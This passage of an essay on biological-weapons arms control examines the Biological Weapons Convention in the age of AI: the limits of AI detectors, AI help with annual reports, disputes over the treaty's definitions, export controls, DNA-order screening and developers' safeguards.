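Even a very accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms, because violations are rare. An invented example shows why.

Suppose the world has 10,000 relevant laboratories, of which 5 are breaking the treaty. A detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. It would find 4 or 5 of the guilty laboratories. But 1% of the other 9,995 is about 100, so investigators would receive roughly 104 flags, of which about 4% were real:

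4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 99.95) ≈ 4.3%

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise the share of real flags to about 31%. A second test with the original error rates, applied only to the flagged laboratories, would raise it to about 80% if the two tests' errors were independent. This is why VEREX preferred combinations of measures. But independence is hard to achieve. If an innocent company's large order of growth medium triggered a false alarm in the first model, it might well trigger one in a second model that also used purchase records. A visit to the company would provide a different kind of evidence.

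An inspectorate could manage about 100 visits. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check the 100 flags. Almost all of them would be wrong, and each government could choose which to publicise as accusations.

The example also optimistically assumes that the error rates are known. Estimating how many violators a model catches requires testing it on known violators. About 25 states are believed to have run offensive programmes over the past century, according to Lentzos's UNIDIR paper. Most of the programmes were small, and many came to light only after they had ended. They provide very little data for training or testing a model, and a future programme designed to evade AI might not resemble them.

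### SIPRI's more modest uses

Smith and colleagues consider AI verification largely untested and would rather start by applying AI to paperwork. They first suggest using it in laboratories, many of which already keep digital records of samples, supplies, equipment and room access. A model could compare these records and flag, for example, unusually frequent withdrawals of samples by one person, so that a national inspector would know where to look. Drug manufacturers already use AI to monitor production in similar ways, but Smith and colleagues found little public evidence of how far laboratories have adopted it for oversight.

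They also propose tamper-evident logs based on distributed ledgers, the technology behind blockchains. The software calculates a hash, a short code derived from a document's contents, and stores it with the time in a shared record. If anyone later changes the document, its hash no longer matches the stored one. A matching hash would show that a report had not been altered since its submission, but not that the report was accurate. Shared ledgers also need enough users. In 2022, Maersk and IBM announced that they would close their ledger for the shipping industry because too few companies had joined.

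The third use is the annual reports, which the treaty's members call confidence-building measures. States introduced them in 1986 as a stopgap while they waited for something stronger. The forms cover high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks, relevant publications, legislation, vaccine factories and past weapons work. SIPRI's authors call the reports voluntary. Lentzos calls them politically binding, because states agreed by consensus to submit them. Either way, many do not:

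| Reporting record, as of mid-2025 | States parties | Share of 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Every year since 2020 | 60 | 32% |
| Some years since 2020 | 76 | 40% |
| Before 2020 only | 18 | 9.5% |
| Never | 35 | 19% |

136 states have reported at least once since 2020. Smith and colleagues suggest that a language model could extract facts from scanned documents, compare a draft with earlier years and prepare tables for officials to check. If a laboratory listed in the previous report were missing from the draft, the model would flag the omission before the government submitted the form. This could be especially useful where the one official who understood the forms has moved to another job. As of March 2026, no state was known to be using AI for these reports.

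### Is capacity really the problem?

The case for these tools depends on why reports are missing. Smith and colleagues write that analyses consistently attribute the problem more to administrative burden, weak institutional continuity and a lack of capacity than to political resistance. They cite only one analysis, a 2023 article by de Vries on how states carry out the convention domestically.

Their figures partly support the claim. The 76 states that report only in some years evidently don't object to reporting in principle, and staff shortages could easily explain the gaps. Reporting follows a similar pattern under UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. By 2022, 185 of the 193 UN members had submitted the compulsory first report, but only 124 had provided further information.

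However, only eight UN members had failed to submit the first report under Resolution 1540, so most of the 35 countries that have never reported under the biological convention must have submitted that one. A single report is less work than an annual one, but governments with few staff seem able to produce a report when the Security Council demands it. Many of them may lack a reason to prioritise the convention's annual report, and software would not give them one. A country with no biodefence programme or high-containment laboratory would have little to enter on several of the forms anyway.

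Capacity explains even less about what states choose to disclose. The Soviet weapons programme continued until 1991, four years after the reports began. By the 2016 review conference, only 30 states had made their reports public, although publishing a finished report takes little effort. An AI tool that checks reports for consistency would not have exposed the Soviet programme unless the Soviet reports had contained inconsistencies. It might also help a dishonest government produce a more consistent false report.

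On this evidence, lack of capacity probably explains many of the missing reports, but not the omissions that matter most for detecting a weapons programme. Donors could test the capacity explanation cheaply by offering staff and software to the 35 countries that have never reported and seeing how many start. Many of those countries may first need help creating digital records that an AI tool can read, and Smith and colleagues would count this help as part of the cooperation that Article X promises.

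### Early trials

Two projects presented at UNIDIR's August 2026 dialogues address narrower technical questions. In one, VERTIC, a verification NGO, worked with King's College London to adapt a method from nuclear inspections. The IAEA maps the routes by which a country could acquire a nuclear weapon and looks for signs that it is taking one of those routes. The researchers mapped the routes for hypothetical biological weapons programmes, from obtaining an agent to turning it into a weapon, and listed what an outsider might observe at each stage.

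They then compared these signs with what the annual reports cover and found important gaps. It is useful to know this before automating the reports, because a model that processes the current forms perfectly would still miss whatever they leave out. The comparison could also help states decide which extra measures would be worth their cost and intrusion.

The VERIBIO project, run by the University of Hamburg and the Technical University of Hamburg, is studying how inspectors could use AI to monitor an industrial plant that grows bacteria without learning the company's secrets. Concern about exposing such secrets helped turn the drug industry against the 2001 protocol. The project's model is trained to recognize the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain and detect deviations, which might mean that someone has substituted a strain that produces something harmful.

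This is much easier than searching the world's purchase records for a hidden programme, because the model has a known process to compare against. The research is at an early stage, and harmless variation between batches could cause false alarms. It would also work only at plants whose owners and governments had agreed to monitoring.

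## Changing the treaty's text or adding rules outside it

Scientific advisers and AI for paperwork would leave the convention's ban unchanged. Some scholars think the ban itself needs attention, because its drafters had bacterial cultures in mind, not software. Others think the wording is sound and the gaps lie in how governments apply it, or in matters that a treaty between governments cannot easily govern, such as a company's decision to put a model online.

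### Is the definition too narrow?

Two papers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's 2025 competition for young authors take opposing positions. In *Redefining Biological Weapons*, Borkar, Kumar and Connors (2025) argue that the treaty's definition implicitly concerns disease in humans, animals and plants, and so misses two kinds of attack. The first, which they call metabolic sabotage, is the release of microbes that eat away at materials. Bacteria already corrode steel pipes and crumble the concrete in sewers. Because these bacteria make nobody ill, they are not on the lists of dangerous organisms that biosecurity rules rely on.

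In the second kind of attack, a hacker might alter an order at a DNA company so that the machine prints the gene for a toxin, or might shut down a vaccine plant. Their example is NotPetya, malware that in 2017 halted vaccine production at the drug company Merck for months and cost it more than $1.3 billion.

Borkar and colleagues want a review conference or a special meeting to affirm new definitions. Biological agents would include those that harm "inanimate entities", and biological weapons would include computer code meant to produce such agents or to disrupt the supply of "a critical biological commodity".

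Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for UNIDIR, also lists military materiel, alongside agriculture and AI-enabled risks, among the things that new measures must cover. Article I does not mention disease or victims. It bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, so a state that stockpiled steel-eating bacteria to wreck a rival's pipelines would seem to be in breach already. States could simply confirm this. The clause on code is a much bigger step, because it would make NotPetya a biological weapon although it involved no organism or toxin. It would also extend the convention to ransomware, when the convention has no inspectors even for an anthrax outbreak.

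In *The INTENT Framework*, Bijl, Cürük and Ding defend the treaty's existing definition because its test of purpose covers AI-designed pathogens like any others. They think its weakness is that nobody can prove purpose. They propose scoring laboratories from 1 (safe) to 4 (alarming) on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and transparency, then averaging the four scores. A laboratory in the worst tier could face a formal investigation without proof of hostile intent.

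Averaging the scores can hide a high technical risk. A laboratory that scored 4 for technical risk and 1 for everything else would average 1.75, between the two safest tiers. A competent state weapons programme might well keep excellent records and train its staff properly, which would lower its average. A poor country's public health laboratory could score badly for lack of money. Bijl and colleagues accept that their scheme blurs the line between accidents and violations, and would link it to help for poorer countries.

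The dispute over Cuba's accusation against the United States, one of their own examples, also counts against them. Denmark and the Netherlands said that the convention did not cover insects. Scoring laboratories would not have settled that disagreement, because it was about what the words "biological agents" meant.

Established writers commonly hold that the treaty's definition is sufficient. A Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, which Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) reposted as *¿Cuál será el impacto de la IA en el tratado*, states, "An AI-augmented biological weapon is still a biological weapon". De Vries, the lawyer who wrote for the Lieber Institute, likewise calls the prohibition comprehensive but warns that new science and shifting geopolitics are straining it.

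### Giordano's "treaty gap"

In *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, James Giordano (2025), who directs a centre on disruptive technology at the US National Defense University, describes five deficits in the treaty: strained definitions, weak verification, poor coverage of non-state groups, rules that have not kept up with digital transfers, and a promise of scientific cooperation that has become entangled with security.

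Giordano also criticizes the convention's definitions because a weapon may now be a workflow rather than an object. The workflow runs from design software through ordered DNA and repeated testing to large-scale production, and every step has ordinary uses. The convention clearly prohibits the weapon at the end, but governments can argue indefinitely about when the earlier steps stopped being peaceful.

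To help settle such arguments, Giordano proposes a "living" annex that states would update on a fixed schedule. It would leave Article I unchanged and contain a shared vocabulary, categories graded by risk, and agreed signs of suspicious activity based on processes and scale as well as lists of agents. A few months later, in *Breaking (Bad) Biotech*, Giordano (2026) called for a revised version and interpretation of the convention itself. One of the two cases behind that call was a report by European governments that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a toxin from poison dart frogs. The case is weak evidence for a new text because governments already had rules to invoke but lacked a way to enforce them. Article I covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", and governments have treated the poisoning as a breach of the chemical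 weapons ban.

Amending the text would also be awkward. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect once a majority of states parties accept it, but only for those that have accepted it. Some states would be bound by one definition of a biological weapon and the rest by another for years, perhaps permanently.

Review conferences can use the gentler method of recording a common understanding of the existing words. Dando and Pearson (2016) describe how the 1996 conference did this to extend the norm to molecular biology and applications of genome research. But a common understanding needs consensus. According to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, a brief from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, allegations of weapons research prevented the 2022 conference from agreeing on its article-by-article review. Giordano's annex would require similar agreement for every update, and the essay does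 not explain how states would reach it.

### A worked example: releasing a design tool

Suppose a company in a member country builds an AI protein-design model for drug research and lets anyone download it. The convention's requirements depend on what happens afterward.

| Event | Position under the convention | Who has a duty |
|---|---|---|
| The company publishes the tool | No article forbids it | The company's government, if controls are "necessary" under Article IV |
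| A customer turns a design into a toxin to poison people | The toxin is a banned item under Article I | The government with jurisdiction over the customer, under Article IV |
| A government uses the tool in a weapons programme | Breach of Article I | That government |
| A government gives the tool to another state's weapons programme | Breach of Article III | The government that gave it |
| A government gives the tool to a terrorist group | Unclear under Article III, but Security Council Resolution 1540 forbids it | The government that gave it |

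Article I does not cover the tool itself, because it is neither an agent nor a toxin, and the company designed it to find medicines, not for hostile use. But a government that had its scientists use the tool to develop a weapon would breach the article, because development is itself prohibited. The breach could begin before anyone had made a molecule.

The uncertainty in the last row comes from the wording of Article III, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. The article bans transfers to "any recipient whatsoever", but only of the items in Article I, which probably do not include general-purpose software. Its ban on assistance is broad enough to include software, but it covers only help to states, groups of states and international organisations, not help to terrorists.

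Article IV matters most for the company. It calls for "any necessary measures", so the government must at least make it illegal for the company's staff and customers to produce a biological weapon. Whether the government must also test the tool before release, or restrict who can download it, depends on what "necessary" means. The article that UNDEF reposted argues that the measures required will change as technology does, which seems to be a correct reading of the treaty. But one government could decide that powerful design tools need a licence and another that its criminal law is enough, and the text gives no clear way to choose between them.

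The convention places no duties on a company that supplies an AI model. The company doesn't have to assess the model, keep records of users or report a suspicious one unless its government passes a law requiring it. If a customer lives abroad, the duty to prevent misuse falls mainly on the customer's government. A stricter law in the company's own country cannot recall copies of the model that people have already made.

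States could narrow this gap without an amendment. The 2027 review conference could record an understanding that "necessary measures" include assessing biological design tools before release, much as the 1996 conference did for genome research. This understanding would still bind only governments, but it would give them a common standard to write into national law.

### The rules outside the treaty

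Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, extends the duty to keep biological weapons from non-state groups to every UN member, including countries outside the convention. Compliance is uneven, with gaps in reporting, and Smith and colleagues found that only 38 of the 193 UN members had submitted an action plan for carrying out the resolution. Giordano points out that the resolution commits countries to building legal capacity but does not set out how to run a laboratory. He would add specific benchmarks for areas such as laboratory licensing and enforcement, with assistance for countries that cannot meet them alone.

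Export controls work through lists. An exporter applies for a licence if a product matches the technical description of a listed item, and officials then consider who the buyer is and what the buyer wants it for. A suspicious use or customer can trigger the licence requirement even for an unlisted item. The Australia Group, a voluntary group of governments, keeps common control lists of pathogens, toxins and equipment.

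This system works better for equipment such as fermenters than for software. Someone who downloads a free design tool may never deal with an exporter, and the tool could help them find a dangerous gene sequence that nobody has listed. Even exporters who want to comply have trouble classifying software and technology still in development. AI is not yet much help with this. Smith and colleagues report that general chatbots often misclassify products because they do not reliably track the conditions and exceptions in the lists. Australia's defence department offers exporters a chatbot trained on Australian export law, but warns that its answers may be wrong.

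Export controls are also the rules outside the convention that cause the most disagreement among its members. The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists transfer controls among the issues that remained deeply contested in August 2026.

Screening of DNA orders applies later, when someone tries to turn a digital design into a molecule. A DNA company compares each order with sequences it knows to be dangerous and checks who the customer is. Several countries have taken steps towards such screening. Giordano considers it one of the most practical places to act and wants an international minimum standard, with checks on intended use for high-risk orders. He was still calling for one in December 2025, which suggests that practice is uneven. A customer turned away by a careful company can try a less careful one. Comparing sequences also works least well for those that AI makes newly possible, which behave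 like a known toxin without resembling it. And if a hacker changed an order after the company had approved it, as Borkar and colleagues fear, screening at the point of sale would miss the change.

Cloud laboratories could offer another checkpoint, because their operators can verify customers and refuse experiments. The Bulletin article suggests that countries may have to amend their laws to cover access to these laboratories, and that companies could voluntarily review one another's safety and security procedures. Seven years after Bio Plus X recommended international talks on customer screening, the scholars writing about cloud laboratories still describe a gap and cite no agreed standard that would fill it. Such a standard also wouldn't affect someone with their own laboratory.

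AI developers can act before any of these checks by blocking dangerous requests or limiting who may use a model. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) begins with an example from 7 April 2026. Anthropic announced that day that it was restricting public access to Claude Mythos Preview, then its most advanced model, because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in software. The decision had nothing to do with biology, but it shows how quickly a developer can act compared with a treaty conference. However, a restriction that a company chooses for itself does not bind its competitors, and the company can lift it. Safeguards are weaker still for models that people download, since users can modify their own copies.

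### Which should lead?

One argument for relying on outside rules is that the companies building the technology have no seat at the convention. The Nuclear Threat Initiative reported in a spring 2026 survey that protein design tools were still improving and that commercial AI companies were investing heavily in the life sciences. Yet none of the four speakers came from a major AI developer at the online briefing on AI design tools held by UNIDIR and the convention's secretariat, *How can the Biological Weapons Convention address the dual-use challenges* (2025). Other organisations find it easier to bring the relevant experts together. For example, the roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) included experts from industry, universities and government.

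Another argument for rules outside the treaty is speed. Procedural deadlock prevented both the Working Group and the annual Meeting of States Parties from agreeing on substantive results in 2025, whereas a DNA company can change its screening software without needing 190 governments to agree. The customers who most worry biosecurity specialists are individuals and small groups, who do not take part in treaty diplomacy. For these reasons, Giordano wants a standing forum of companies, scientists, funders and journals that is linked to the convention but free of its constraints.

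Outside rules do much less to restrain governments, however, because customer checks and model safeguards are of little use against a state that has its own laboratories, DNA synthesisers and AI researchers. Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say* recounts that in 2019 American defence officials raised concerns with their Chinese counterparts about experiments on marine neurotoxins in China's military laboratories. A DNA seller cannot resolve concerns like these, because they are about a state's purposes, which are the subject of Article I.

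The convention also has a broader membership than the voluntary arrangements. SIPRI's latest count is 190 states parties, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. A limited group of countries writes the Australia Group's lists, and the Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, so most of the countries that must follow these rules had no part in writing them. Bio Plus X warned in 2019 that debate might shift from the convention to other forums. If it does, the countries that already complain about Article X will have even less say over the rules for AI, and less reason to enforce them.

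Smith and colleagues advise governments to use complementary forums "without creating parallel standards". This advice applies to the use of AI and tamper-evident ledgers to help with laboratory oversight, export licensing and reporting, not to AI regulation in general. They want officials to share experience through the Australia Group and the Resolution 1540 process, agree voluntarily on compatible record formats and avoid new reporting duties. They recommend this because the convention, the resolution and the Australia Group have different memberships, so no single forum can align them all.

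The same reasoning applies fairly well to screening and cloud laboratories, where incompatible national rules would burden honest companies and leave gaps that dishonest customers could exploit. It applies less well to AI developers' safeguards, because the convention has no standard for these that another forum could duplicate, and creating one would have to wait for consensus among member states.

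Filippa Lentzos, who is also an associate researcher at SIPRI, treats the convention as central and the outside rules as support. *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter in the 2026 SIPRI Yearbook, says that export controls, Resolution 1540 and the UN's investigation mechanism all "bolster" parts of the ban. It describes the norm against biological weapons as strong but difficult to turn into institutions that work. Lentzos's 2019 paper for UNIDIR had already called for new thinking about the structures, science and actors involved in governing research open to misuse. Giordano cites Lentzos's 2025 yearbook chapter to support the claim that the convention's value has faded, but Lentzos's own conclusion is considerably less drastic.

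*Science Diplomacy to Reinforce the Biological Weapons Convention* (Saric, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025), which Lentzos co-wrote with four colleagues for Global Policy, sets out a practical programme. It proposes an international code of conduct for life scientists, a scientific advisory mechanism, training for laboratory staff and diplomats, and better public communication to counter disinformation about laboratories. None of these measures involves a new definition, and only some depend on consensus in Geneva. Kenya, with technical support from Switzerland and South Africa, for the first time involved people from 37 institutions in preparing its annual report to the convention. Botswana followed the example of Kenya and South Africa by submitting its first report in 2022, and now helps its neighbours with theirs.
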